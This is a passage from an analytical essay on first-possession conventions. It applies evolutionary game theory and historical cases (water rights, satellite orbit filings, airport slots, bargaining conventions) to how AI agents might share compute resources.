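If owners live longer than that, floaters challenge them in some or all encounters. Suppose owners and floaters both die at a rate of 0.5, and each floater visits ten occupied territories per unit of time. Under the researchers' formula, floaters challenge in 10 percent of encounters if half of the losers die, and in all encounters if only a tenth die.

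Occasional challenges can be stable because fighting reduces the number of floaters. If floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, and the survivors find vacancies sooner, which makes waiting more attractive. Owners face no comparable restraint, because having fewer floaters makes a territory safer and therefore more worth defending. The model therefore produces owners that fight harder than challengers without assuming that owners are stronger.

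Kokko and colleagues then ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and visiting rates, each time starting from a population in which everyone fought. In 592 cases the population came to respect owners completely or partly, and in 398 everyone went on fighting. The reverse convention took over in only 10 cases. In those, owners died on average 44 times as fast as floaters, which may help explain why the reverse convention is so rare in nature.

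Differences in strength reduced floaters' challenges to owners but did not end them. In one comparison, half of the animals were strong from birth and always beat weak ones. Strong animals made up 94 percent of owners and 48 percent of floaters. Floaters challenged in 23 percent of encounters, down from about 40 percent when all animals were equally strong.

Software agents don't breed or die in fights, so these numbers don't apply to them. The closest equivalent to an owner's death is the end of a claim, and a floater's death is probably closest to running out of money or losing access. If a failed challenge results only in a rejected request, δ is near zero and the agent should keep trying. In the model, floaters that live longer challenge less because they can wait for a vacancy. An AI agent that can wait a long time might also challenge less, but only if claims eventually end.

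### When the same holders stay on top

A's advantage survives open conflict only if its larger holdings make it almost unbeatable or if challenges are rare. Suppose a permanent claim to a site is worth 20, and a challenger would keep any site it captured but lose only 1 if defeated. The challenger gains by fighting if its chance of winning is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If A's holdings let it win 97 fights in 100, even a challenger with this little to lose gives up. If A wins only 90 in 100, the challenger attacks in every period, and the chance that A still has a particular site after seven periods is about 48 percent.

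A reputation for fighting back can make intrusions rare. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models intruders that know how likely each owner is to fight. Suppose an intruder takes 2 units whether or not the owner resists, and an owner that resists loses 1 more. Without reputations, resisting only adds to the owner's loss. But if intruders visit a passive owner 80 percent of the time and an aggressive one 20 percent, the passive owner loses 1.6 on average and the aggressive one only 0.6. Defense can therefore evolve in the model even when it never saves anything from the intruder who is present. The result applies to resources that an intruder can take in part, such as food within a territory, and not to takeovers of the whole territory. An AI agent that guards its processors against small unauthorized uses would be a closer match than one fighting to keep a whole cluster.

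Holders can also discourage challenges by giving latecomers a share of the income, which they would risk losing in a fight. *Facing the crowd* models latecomers who join an owner as subordinates and never evict it. In that model, owners put less effort into defense as latecomers become more numerous. Suppose B has a one-in-five chance of taking everything from A and would get nothing if it lost. B would then accept any lasting share of the income above 20 percent, and would accept less if fighting also destroyed part of the prize. A strong holder can thus avoid a fight and still keep most of what it claimed.

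Early movers are most likely to keep their advantage when their claims last or renew in their favor, their holdings help them claim new resources, and latecomers have either too little chance of winning a fight or too much to lose by starting one. Latecomers could lose a share of the income, access to other resources, or the protection of an authority that punishes anyone who takes what another holds. If they have none of these to lose and a fair chance of winning, permanent claims give them a strong reason to fight.

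## The race to claim first, and the record in water, orbits and airport slots

The agents in the earlier examples paid nothing to become holders. But if the first to arrive gets the resource, agents will spend money to arrive first. In the running example, a holder gets 4 and a challenger gets nothing, so an agent would pay up to 4 to be the holder. So although the convention prevents waste after a claim, it encourages agents to waste money competing to claim first.

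### What two racers spend

Suppose two agents race for a prize that each values at 100. Each chooses how much to spend, the bigger spender wins, and neither gets its money back. Economists call this an all-pay contest. Neither agent can settle on a fixed amount, because if one always spent 60, the other would win by spending 61, and the first would then do better by spending 62 or nothing.

In equilibrium, each agent picks its spending at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. An agent that spends x wins with probability x/100, so its expected gain is 100 × x/100 − x, which is zero for any x. Each spends 50 on average, so the two agents together spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize.

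By the same reasoning, two equal agents racing to be the holder in the running example would spend a combined 4 at every meeting and average a payoff of zero. With no convention, they sometimes fought but still averaged 1.2. A race can therefore leave agents worse off than the fights it replaces. This is close to the worst case because it assumes the spending has no other use, whereas an agent that won by buying a faster network connection would still have the connection afterwards.

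Now suppose one agent values the prize at 100 and the other at only 50. The weaker agent will never spend more than 50, so the stronger one doesn't need to either. In equilibrium, the stronger agent is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 50. The weaker one spends nothing half of the time and otherwise chooses in the same way. If the weaker agent spends x, it wins with probability x/50, so it breaks even on average. If the stronger one spends x, it wins with probability 1/2 + x/100, so its expected gain is 100 × (1/2 + x/100) − x = 50. On average, the stronger agent spends 25 and the weaker one 12.5, for a total of 37.5.

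| Weaker agent's value | Total spending | Stronger agent's expected gain | Stronger agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| **50** | 37.5 | 50 | 75% |
| **10** | 5.5 | 90 | 95% |

The agents race in the same way if both value the prize at 100 but one must pay twice as much for the same speed, perhaps because its developer has slower chips. Total spending is then 50, because the slower agent pays more for its efforts, and the leader's expected gain is still 50. Unequal racers waste less than equal ones, and the leader keeps more of the prize's value. Helping a latecomer catch up can therefore make the race more wasteful.

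A small lead can even end a race. In the model of research competition in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm that cannot overtake its rival has no reason to compete. Firms do compete if they learn about each other's research only after a delay, because one of them might leap ahead unseen. But as the delay shrinks to zero, a slight head start is again enough to end the race. AI agents that could watch each other's progress in real time would therefore race little, and the early leader would nearly always win. Developers would race for longer if they kept their work secret, and so would agents racing to make a binding demand first.

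### Arriving too early

Racers can also waste a resource by claiming it before it is useful. *Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) made this argument about inventions, and *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock) applied it to land.

Haddock imagines Eastern farmers looking at an empty plot in the West. The resources needed to run a farm earn 200 a year in the East. On the Western plot they would earn less at first, but the return rises by 10 a year and reaches 200 in year t. The best plan is to leave the plot empty until then.

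But a farmer who waits until t will find somebody else there. Moving one year early loses only 10 and secures the higher income of all later years. Other farmers can see this too, so one of them will move two years early, another three, and so on. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the extra income after t and the losses from moving ten years early are both worth 1,100 in year t. Somebody therefore takes the plot ten years early, and the early losses cancel the whole benefit of farming it. This is the race in the title of Anderson and Hill's (1990) article, *The Race for Property Rights*.

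An AI developer might similarly reserve electricity or chips years before it could use them well, because waiting would leave them to a rival.

Haddock considered several remedies. A tax on Western farms that rose exactly as fast as their returns would remove the reason to hurry, but officials would need a lot of information to set it correctly. An auction is simpler. The government claims the plot and sells it, and competing bidders push the price up to the value of the future surplus. Having paid that much, the winner gains nothing by moving before t. The United States does roughly this with minerals on its continental shelf. However, governments may race each other to become the seller.

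A time limit solves part of the problem. Suppose the farmer's title ends ten years after t and the government then auctions the plot. The extra income up to that point is worth only about 290, so the first farmer arrives five years early instead of ten, and the losses are about 214 instead of 1,100.

An auction also requires the seller to know what it is selling. Nobody in the 1700s could have auctioned radio frequencies, because nobody knew they existed. For things that people have yet to discover or invent, Haddock accepted first possession with a time limit, as in patent law. Kitch went further in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, replying to Barzel that patents can work better than auctions. In his view, an early claim to a roughly defined idea stops rivals from competing for it and lets the holder develop it in an orderly way.

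The size of each claim matters too. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes possessing a resource's whole stock from possessing a single flow from it. For example, the owner of a whole oil field can pump at a sensible pace, but if several owners share a field and each owns only the oil it has brought up, they drill too many wells and pump too fast.

For an AI agent, a lasting claim to a machine is like owning the field, and a claim to its next free hour is like owning a barrel. In the earlier examples, short claims gave challengers less reason to fight. But if speed decides who gets the next claim, hourly claims also make agents race every hour. A lottery avoids these races because acting faster doesn't improve an agent's chance of winning.

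### Who upholds the claims

Water rights, satellite orbits and airport slots have long been allocated first come, first served. Courts, a treaty and regulators uphold the claims, so we can't infer from the survival of these systems whether AI agents would respect each other's claims without enforcement. Haddock called first possession a civilized form of "mightiest possession", because someone must be strong enough to uphold it. American Indians had possessed the land of the interior first, but US law did not recognize them as its owners, and the government sold much of it to others. AI agents have no legal standing, so a court would deal with their developers or users.

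These systems do show what can happen to early claims once an authority accepts them, and how much later corrections achieve.

### Water in the American West

In much of the western United States, the first person to divert water from a stream and put it to use gained a lasting right to that amount, under a rule called prior appropriation. In a dry year, the holder of the oldest right gets the full amount before the holder of the next oldest gets anything. Suppose three farms have rights to 40, 30 and 30 units, from oldest to newest, and the stream carries only 60. The farms get 40, 20 and 0. If they shared the shortage in proportion to their rights, they would get 24, 18 and 18.

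The early farmers' advantage has lasted as long as the system. The San Luis People's Ditch, which settlers dug in 1852, still has Colorado's oldest water right in continuous use.

The economists Leonard and Libecap disagree that the rush for water wasted its value. Early claimants didn't know where the best places to divert a stream were. Later claimants learned about the land and the water from earlier claims, although fewer good sites were left. As long as people respected existing claims and conditions stayed stable, Leonard and Libecap saw no reason for the rush to use up the gains, given the number of claimants and the amount of water. Barzel's result depends on many rivals knowing what the same plot will be worth, whereas a settler who finds a good site and starts irrigating at once has not arrived too early.

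The rush still produced unequal holdings. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a paper on the same water rights, describes a hierarchy of claims of different value, which later became the basis for trade in water. Latecomers could move up this hierarchy only by paying earlier claimants.

Western states have long required holders of water rights to keep using their water or risk losing the right to it. This makes some abandoned water available to others, but it can discourage saving water, since a farmer who uses less may be left with a smaller right.

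The Supreme Court made a stronger correction in 1908, when it ruled in *Winters v. United States* that the 1888 agreement creating the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana had also reserved water for the people living there. Such a right dates from the reservation's creation, no matter when its residents begin to use the water, so it ranks ahead of any right that settlers acquired later. The Court still ranked rights by date, but it moved the reservation's residents ahead of some existing users.

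### Satellite orbits and frequencies

Satellites that use the same frequencies can interfere with one another. To prevent this, governments register their satellites' frequencies and orbits with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The ITU describes its basic procedure as "first come, first served". A government publishes its plans, negotiates with governments whose earlier filings the new satellites might affect, and records the frequencies. Later filers must then avoid interfering with those frequencies.

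The few countries able to launch satellites in the 1960s and 1970s had the first chance at positions in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. An operator can keep a good position for decades by replacing old satellites with new ones.

As this orbit began to fill, ITU members set aside some frequencies for all countries. Each country got a predetermined orbital position that it could use at any time, so a country with no satellites could not lose its place by launching late. These plans cover a considerable part of the frequencies used in space, but they don't always fit what countries now want to build. ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020) describes a special procedure, adopted in 2019, for countries planning domestic service beyond what their original reservation allows.

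Outside the plans, a government normally has seven years to bring a filing into use. An operator can meet this deadline by moving a satellite to the position for a short time, registering the network there, and moving the satellite away again. ITU figures reported by Space Intel Report in January 2023 showed that operators had used 28 percent of the geostationary satellites launched since 2015 to help register networks at other positions.

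An operator could once reserve a place in lower orbits for a network of thousands of satellites by launching just one. ITU members responded in 2019 by setting deployment deadlines for certain frequencies and services. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, an operator must deploy 10 percent of its satellites within two years after the period for bringing the filing into use, 50 percent within five years, and all of them within seven. An operator that falls short must normally shrink its filing. Because the initial period lasts seven years, a filing can reserve room for satellites that reach orbit up to 14 years later.

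An ITU list from April 2025 shows the effect:

| Filing | Satellites planned | Satellites deployed | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **STEAM-1 (Norway)** | 4,408 | 442 | Met |
| **L5 (United Kingdom)** | 2,692 | 279 | Met |
| **STEAM-2 (Norway)** | 1,312 | 133 | Met |
| **MCSAT LEO (France)** | 774 | 77 | Met |
| **AST-NG-NC-QV (France)** | 5,538 | 1 | August 2025 |
| **3ECOM-1 (Liechtenstein)** | 288 | 1 | Missed |

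The four largest systems that had met the first deadline are listed with almost exactly 10 percent of their satellites. These may be the numbers operators reported at the deadline, and some may have had more in orbit, but the pattern suggests that operators treat the minimum as a target when they report. Nine filings on the list, each for more than 100 satellites, had a combined 10 satellites in orbit out of 12,748 planned, though most still had time before their first deadline.

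The deadlines did not stop very large claims. According to New Space Economy's *Spectrum Scarcity and the Satellite Broadband Land Grab*, Chinese organizations filed plans in December 2025 for two networks of 96,714 satellites each. *CMR-27 Saga* (2026), from the French spectrum agency ANFR, put the number of satellites in operation at nearly 11,000, so the two networks together would have almost 18 times as many. If the deadlines apply to these filings, the first 10 percent need not be in orbit until about the end of 2034. Nine years may be reasonable for building rockets and satellites, but it is no guide to a sensible deadline for software agents, which can claim and use processors within seconds.

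Latecomers object that a formally equal rule favors those who are ready first. Carlos Manuel Baigorri, head of Brazil's telecommunications regulator, said in a December speech covered in Altagrove's *The president of Brazil's Anatel telecom regulator on changing ITU rules* that countries become able to use orbits at different times, and that those able to use them now should not take everything. He did not explain how to reserve a share of low orbit for each country. A geostationary satellite can serve one country from a fixed position, whereas a low-orbit network passes over the whole world.

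African countries have put a related complaint on the agenda of the ITU's 2027 conference in Shanghai. They argue that early filings in a set of high frequencies could shut out developing countries. A June 2026 briefing from the Ugandan regulator, UCC (2026), describes four options. One is to change nothing. Another would give preference to countries that have no geostationary network recorded in these frequencies and at most one overlapping filing in progress. It might also give them eight years to start instead of seven. A third would set separate rules for geostationary and other satellites. The fourth combines preferences with technical help and possible measures against hoarding.

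The two options built around preferences would protect existing networks and make no retroactive changes. They would help latecomers compete for what remains but, unlike the Supreme Court's ruling on water, would take nothing from those who filed first. Change is also slow at the ITU because its members seek consensus and those with early claims have a vote.

### Airport slots

At crowded airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to use the runway and terminal at a particular time. Under the usual rule, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80 percent of the time has a "grandfather right" to the same series the next year. For example, an airline with a daily slot over a 30-week summer season can cancel up to 42 of its 210 flights and still keep the series. Slots that airlines lose or give up go into a pool, and new entrants get priority for half of them.

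The first airlines to build up schedules at an airport can therefore keep their slots indefinitely. ACI World, the airports' trade association, considers this framework outdated after more than 50 years, according to TTR Weekly's *ACI World challenges airport slot system* (2026). In its press release *Airports Council International World Calls for Modernisation of Outdated Airport Slot System* (2026), ACI World says the framework stifles competition and makes passengers pay. But airports have their own reasons for wanting more say over slots.

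Its European branch cites an analysis of nearly 6,000 routes by the consultancy Oxera. The analysis found that competition and capacity affected fares more than airport charges did, according to *Studie zu knapp 6000 Strecken*, an article in the German trade outlet airliners.de. This supports letting in more competitors, but on its own it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grandfather rights and how much from a shortage of runways.

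Reserving half of the pool for new entrants does little if the pool is small. Suppose airlines give up 2 percent of an airport's slots each year. New entrants then get priority for 1 percent of the airport's slots each year, so after ten years they would hold about 10 percent, even if they kept every one. Those slots might also be at the times established airlines wanted least.

The use rule frees few slots because airlines can easily meet it. An airline with too little demand can keep a slot that might be valuable later by flying half-empty or smaller planes. Like the operators that briefly move a satellite, it can meet the rule while making little use of what it holds.

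In 2026, the British government let airlines return slots under a relief scheme connected with the fuel situation. Such schemes normally let an airline cancel flights without losing its right to the slots. According to *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026), a report from ACL, the company that allocates British airport slots, airlines held 290,677 Heathrow slots for the summer. They could return up to 5 percent in a first round and another 5 percent in a second, but returned 1.3 and 0.3 percent. Across nine British airports, they returned less than 1 percent in total. Airlines may have been hoarding slots, but they may also have wanted to fly nearly all of their schedules, and the 80 percent rule already allowed them to cancel some flights.

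Latecomers can still do well at some airports. Wizz Air's three companies together held about 27,600 Luton slots that summer, close to easyJet's 28,800, although Wizz Air began flying only in 2004. Grandfather rights matter most where airports have little spare capacity and few slot holders want to leave.

### The case for secure early claims

The main defense of these systems is that people invest more when nobody can take away what they hold. Suppose a canal costs 60 to build and would bring in 100 if the water keeps flowing. If there is an even chance that a later arrival will take the water upstream, the canal would bring in only 50 on average, so nobody builds it. A right that ranks ahead of all later claims removes this risk.

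Leonard and Libecap (2019), in *Collective Action by Contract*, make this case for the American West, where private irrigators built much of the irrigation system. In their model, prior appropriation encouraged investment by protecting water from later claims. It also gave each holder a specific amount of water, which made it easier for many different landowners to agree on joint projects. They examined this with data on more than 7,000 water rights in Colorado.

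This is a good argument for making rights secure, but it doesn't show that they should go free to whoever arrives first. A farmer who bought the same right at auction would be just as willing to build a canal. The case for first possession is stronger where nobody can organize an auction, or where people must search before they know what there is to sell, as the early irrigators did. Processor time and electricity are easier to define in advance, so AI developers or governments could usually auction them or allocate them by lottery.

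The investment also determines how long a claim needs to last. A canal may take decades to pay for itself, but an agent that loads data for a ten-hour job needs its processors for about ten hours. A developer building a data center needs a much longer claim. The success of permanent water rights is therefore a poor reason to give AI agents permanent claims to processors.

Haddock opposed first possession for new resources but thought that governments should usually honor existing titles. Taking a title away would not recover the money spent racing for it, and would make other owners less willing to invest. But early movers who expect any later rule to spare what they already hold have more reason to claim as much as possible before the rule arrives. Announcing a time limit or auction in advance weakens that incentive without breaking a promise to anyone who has already invested.

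## Which conventions survive in the long run

Courts and regulators uphold claims to water, orbits and airport slots, and can also change the rules. A convention with no authority behind it changes only when enough agents stop following it. An agent that deviates alone usually does worse. But agents make mistakes, experiment and sometimes refuse terms they dislike, and if enough of them deviate at once, the rest do better by joining them. Given enough time, this will happen to any convention, but some require a much rarer coincidence than others and so last longer.

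### Two ways to share a cluster

Suppose there are two groups of agents, early movers and latecomers. In every round, each agent meets a random member of the other group, and both propose a way to split the next 100 hours on a cluster. If their proposals differ, neither gets any time. Under the unequal convention, the early mover gets 70 hours because it was there first, and the latecomer gets 30. Under the equal convention, each gets 50.

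| | Latecomer names unequal terms | Latecomer names equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Early mover names unequal terms** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |
| **Early mover names equal terms** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

Either convention holds once everyone follows it. A latecomer that asks for 50 when all early movers insist on 70 gets nothing instead of 30, and an early mover that insists on 70 when all latecomers ask for 50 gets nothing instead of 50.

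*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) show how to tell which convention lasts longer. The agents in both models need very little intelligence. In Young's model, an agent knows only part of what others did in the past. It usually chooses the action with the highest payoff against that record, called a best reply, but occasionally makes a mistake. In the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, strategies that are doing well spread, while random changes keep disturbing the population.

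To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every agent knows what the whole of the other group did in the last round. Everyone follows the unequal convention until, in one round, a share p of the early movers mistakenly offer equal terms. A latecomer now expects 50p from naming equal terms and 30(1 − p) from naming unequal ones. Equal terms are better when p is above 30/80, or 0.375. If 38 out of 100 early movers make this mistake, the latecomers switch, and the remaining early movers then have reason to follow. (Some agents must also repeat their last choice out of inertia, or the two groups could keep switching past each other.)

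The latecomers could also start the change. If a share p of them ask for equal terms, an early mover expects 50p from agreeing and 70(1 − p) from insisting, so it agrees when p is above 70/120, or about 0.583. The same reasoning applies to the two ways of leaving the equal convention.

| | Share of early movers who must deviate | Share of latecomers who must deviate |
|---|---|---|
| **To leave the unequal convention** | 0.375 | 0.583 |
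| **To leave the equal convention** | 0.625 | 0.417 |

The resistance is the smallest number of deviations that can tip a population from one convention to another. With 100 agents in each group and random mistakes, it is 38 for leaving the unequal convention and 42 for leaving the equal one. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the chance of 38 at once is roughly proportional to ε³⁸ and the chance of 42 to ε⁴². As ε shrinks, the chance of leaving the equal convention becomes negligible compared with the chance of leaving the unequal one, so the population ends up spending nearly all its time at the equal convention, which is then called stochastically stable.

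Young (1996) notes in *Social Coordination and Social Change* that when there are only two conventions and a mismatch pays nothing, the stable convention is the one with the larger product of payoffs. Equal sharing gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the unequal split gives 70 × 30 = 2,100, so equal sharing is stable. It would still be stable if sharing wasted some time and each agent got only 46 hours, since 46 × 46 = 2,116. The unequal split would be stable instead if early movers could make so much better use of the cluster that it was worth 90 to them and 30 to the latecomers, for a product of 2,700.

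When there are more than two conventions, Young finds, for each one, the set of routes with the lowest total resistance by which the population could reach it from all the others. The convention with the lowest total is stable. One of his examples is property in marriage. If one spouse owns everything, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if they own it jointly, each gets 3. The total is 0.42 for joint ownership and 0.54 for sole ownership by either spouse, so joint ownership is stable. It remains stable as long as it pays each spouse more than √5 (about 2.24), so it can survive even if sharing destroys a quarter of the total value. In Young's view, extreme arrangements are fragile because the group that does badly under them is easily tempted by something new.

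### Deviations with a purpose

This is encouraging for latecomers, but the mechanism is odd. In the cluster example, the unequal convention ends because early movers accidentally offer to give up 20 hours and the latecomers merely accept. The equal convention ends because latecomers accidentally ask for less.

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, argued that people who defy an unequal convention usually do so on purpose. They called a deviation intentional if the agent's own group would gain from everyone adopting it. A latecomer that demands 50 usually gets nothing that day, but latecomers as a group would gain if everyone split equally. If deviations are intentional in this sense, only latecomers demand 50, and only early movers push for a return to 70 and 30.

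When deviations are intentional, each convention can end in only one way. At least 58.3 percent of latecomers must deviate together to end the unequal convention, and at least 62.5 percent of early movers must do so to end the equal one. The equal convention still survives in the long run if the groups are the same size, because with 100 agents in each, it takes 59 latecomers to establish it and 63 early movers to overturn it.

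The result changes once latecomers outnumber early movers by more than about 7 percent (62.5 / 58.3 ≈ 1.07). With 110 latecomers, 65 of them must deviate together, while 63 early movers are still enough to restore the unequal terms. Because members act independently, the larger group is less likely to have most of its members deviate in the same round, which puts it at a disadvantage.

In small groups the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose every agent has a 5 percent chance of an intentional deviation in each round:

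| Early movers | Latecomers | Chance that enough latecomers deviate to end the unequal convention | Chance that enough early movers deviate to end the equal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | **10** | 1 in 360,000 (6 needed) | 1 in 12 million (7 needed) |
| **10** | **20** | 1 in 47 billion (12 needed) | 1 in 12 million (7 needed) |

Adding ten latecomers makes a successful challenge about 130,000 times less likely. If deviations were random, having more latecomers would not hurt them, because the unequal convention would then end most easily through mistakes by early movers.

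Real deviations probably lie between random and fully intentional. Hwang and colleagues therefore assigned a probability of ε to deviations that would help the agent's own group, and ε to the power of ι to those that would harm it. If ι is 1, both kinds are equally likely, and a higher ι makes harmful ones rarer. By their formulas, the unequal convention in the cluster example is stable only if ι is above 5/3 and latecomers outnumber early movers by more than 7 percent. If 1 percent of decisions are helpful deviations, an ι of 5/3 means that harmful ones occur about once in 2,150 decisions.

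People may well pass that threshold. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which participants deviated from the best reply in 20.85 percent of decisions when it was the option they liked less, but in only 2.25 percent when it was the one they preferred. Those rates correspond to an ι of about 2.4. However, the theory assumes that deviations are far rarer than one in five decisions.

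Rarely deviating from a convention harms a group in the same way as being large does. If latecomers' AI agents are trained to be accommodating and almost never refuse the usual terms, they will rarely produce the burst of refusals that could change those terms. Early movers' agents that often ask for a little extra would be more likely to shift the terms in early movers' favor.

The argument also depends on each agent deciding separately. Young considered what happens if a new idea changes several people's behavior at once. If every idea reaches the same small number of people in either group, the ranking of conventions stays the same, because each transition needs proportionally fewer ideas. But if that number varies, the ranking can change. Suppose there are 100 independent early movers and 200 latecomers, and the latecomers run in blocks of 20 copies of the same model that always change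 behavior together. Ending the unequal convention takes 117 latecomers, or six blocks, whereas restoring it takes 63 separate early movers. For software, the number of independent decision-makers may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

### Who deals with whom

So far, every agent has responded to the whole other group. Hwang and colleagues also studied networks in which agents respond only to those they deal with. In the simplest one, early movers and villages of latecomers alternate around a ring, and each deals only with its two neighbors.

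Suppose each village has ten latecomers and everyone follows the equal convention. If both early movers who deal with a village insist on 70 hours in the same round, the whole village gives in. Half of each early mover's partners now accept unequal terms, which is more than the 41.7 percent needed to make insisting worthwhile, so the unequal convention survives there. It then spreads to the next village if only one more early mover, at the edge of the unequal area, insists.

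Starting a pocket of equality is much harder. An early mover deals with 20 latecomers and gives in only if at least 12 of them refuse the unequal terms in the same round. If agents deviate 5 percent of the time, the chance of this in any round is 1 in 47 billion (see the table), compared with 1 in 400 for two particular early movers insisting at once. Once a pocket exists, though, two refusals in the next village are enough to extend it.

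Hwang and colleagues proved that the unequal convention is stochastically stable on this ring if deviations are intentional enough and the villages are large enough. They extended the result to many other networks in which a few early movers can sway a group of latecomers. Unequal knowledge can have a similar effect even when the groups are the same size. A few unusual demands may change the behavior of an agent that observes only two or three members of the other group, while an agent that observes many hardly reacts. A large cloud provider that sees thousands of customers' requests would have this advantage over customers that each deal with two or three providers. The advantage would shrink if customers shared records of the terms they got.

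In the published version of the same paper, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024) reached the same conclusions about group size and networks and added an application to wages. They found that when employers face little competition for workers, a low-wage convention could survive deviations by workers that might otherwise have ended it.

### Serfs, strikers and bus passengers

The 2017 version compares the model with three historical changes. English law never formally repealed serfdom, but the system disappeared between about 1350 and 1450. The Black Death of 1349 had killed up to half of the people in some areas, and peasants also refused their duties more often. In the village of Holywell-cum-Needingworth, historians have counted 191 individual refusals to perform labor services between 1353 and 1403, compared with 21 between 1288 and 1339. In the model, the disadvantaged group can tip the convention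 more easily when it is smaller and when its members refuse more often.

A simpler explanation is that labor had become scarce and lords had to compete for it. Hwang and colleagues reply that serfdom declined mostly a generation after the plague, when real wages were falling, and that many separate customs collapsed together instead of just becoming less burdensome for peasants. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't separate the effect of refusals from that of scarcity, since workers can also refuse more often when labor is scarce.

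In South Africa, strikes by black workers spread from 1973 onward. The share of black workers in manufacturing production jobs grew sharply between 1974 and 1980, a decade before formal negotiations to end apartheid. In the American South, more than 100 cities desegregated their lunch counters within a year of the first sit-in, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 required it. The change was patchy, as the network model would predict. In some towns motels admitted black guests and hotels did not, and in others the reverse happened.

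The comparison is imperfect because churches, unions and civil rights groups coordinated many of the protests in the South, whereas the model's agents deviate independently. Such groups may have mattered so much because they provided the coordination that a large group lacks in the model. Hwang and colleagues also chose cases in which an unequal convention fell, and they left precise statistical tests to later work. The histories make their mechanism plausible but don't establish how much of the change it caused.

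On buses in the segregated South, black passengers gave up their seats to white passengers who boarded later. This was the unequal convention; under the equal one, whoever arrived first kept the seat. First possession was fair in this case because neither group always boarded first. It becomes the unequal convention only when the same group keeps arriving first, as the early movers do in the cluster example.

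### Which bargain survives

Agents could divide the cluster in many ways besides 70–30 and 50–50. Which division lasts longest then depends on how agents deviate from the convention, and economists have linked the main kinds of deviation to well-known solutions to the problem of fair bargaining.

Young (1996) showed that if deviations are random and equally likely, the population approaches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) found that if deviations are equally likely but intentional, the population approaches the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two payoffs.

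In their example, three contracts are possible, giving the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. Random deviations select the middle contract, which gives each side a third of its best possible payoff. Intentional deviations select the first, because 5 × 60 is the largest product. Moving from the first contract to the second would require 75 percent of the poorer side to demand 12 together, while moving back would require only 71 percent of the richer side to demand 60. Intentional deviations can thus preserve a more unequal contract than random ones would.

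Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, added the possibility that agents deviate less often when it costs them more, which economists model with the "logit" choice rule. Suppose an early mover earns 2 from each hour on the cluster, thanks to better software, and a latecomer earns 1. The four kinds of deviation would lead to these divisions of the 100 hours:

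| Deviations | Solution | Early mover's hours and earnings | Latecomer's hours and earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random, equally likely** | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 hours, earns 100 | 50 hours, earns 50 |
| **Intentional, equally likely** | Nash | 50 hours, earns 100 | 50 hours, earns 50 |
| **Random, rarer when costly** | Logit | 41 hours, earns 83 | 59 hours, earns 59 |
| **Intentional, rarer when costly** | Egalitarian | 33 hours, earns 67 | 67 hours, earns 67 |

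The last row gives both sides equal earnings. When possible divisions are very close together, about half of a group must deviate to move the convention a small step in either direction, so the outcome depends mostly on how often each group tries to move it. The poorer group tries more often because it loses less when a demand fails. The convention that lasts longest is therefore the one under which the poorer side does as well as possible. This result assumes that the two groups are equally large and that a loss of the same size discourages both equally. The second assumption might not hold for AI agents trained with different rewards.

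Hwang, Lim and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 students in Hong Kong to see how people actually deviate. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played for 200 rounds, choosing among five possible divisions. If a pair chose the same division, both got paid according to it; otherwise they got nothing that round. The students knew what their own group could earn and what the other group had chosen in the previous round, but not what the other group could earn.

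More than 90 percent of the students' choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 could be read as intentional because the student asked for more than the best reply would have given. Some of these would have occurred by chance, but in four of the six situations with enough data, the share of such demands was well above what random choice would produce. The students also deviated more often when the best reply paid them less, at rates from 2 to 11 percent.

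Both findings match the conditions for the egalitarian solution, and the researchers considered it the most likely norm in the long run. But only one session settled on it, while three settled on the Nash solution and one on a division that both remaining solutions predicted. The researchers pointed out that 200 rounds can't show which norm would last longest. In three pilot sessions, students could see the other group's payoffs, and all three settled on the egalitarian division within a few rounds. This is slight evidence that ideas of fairness from outside the laboratory can determine which norm is adopted long before rare deviations do.

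### What the long-run results leave out

Small changes in how agents err can change which convention survives. *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin* (Hwang and Newton, 2014) describes a game with three conventions, which give the two sides payoffs of (7, 5), (6, 6) and (5, 7). A fourth outcome, with payoffs of (0, 10), can't last because the first side gets nothing from it, but the second side can be drawn away from a convention by the chance of getting 10.

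With one agent on each side and errors rarer the more an agent loses by making them, (6, 6) lasts longest, because under the other two conventions one agent gets only 5 and has less to lose. With ten agents on each side and all errors equally likely, (5, 7) lasts longest, because the second side is harder to tempt away from 7 than from 5 or 6. With ten on each side and errors again rarer when agents lose more by them, (7, 5) lasts longest, because the errors needed to end it involve the largest total loss. At minimum, three agents on the first side give up 7 each and then all ten on the second side give up 0.5 each, for a total of 26, compared with 24 for (6, 6) and 25 for (5, 7). Hwang and Newton note that for any stable convention, one can construct a pattern of errors that selects it. A forecast for AI agents would therefore need data on how those agents deviate, and it could change with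 each new model.

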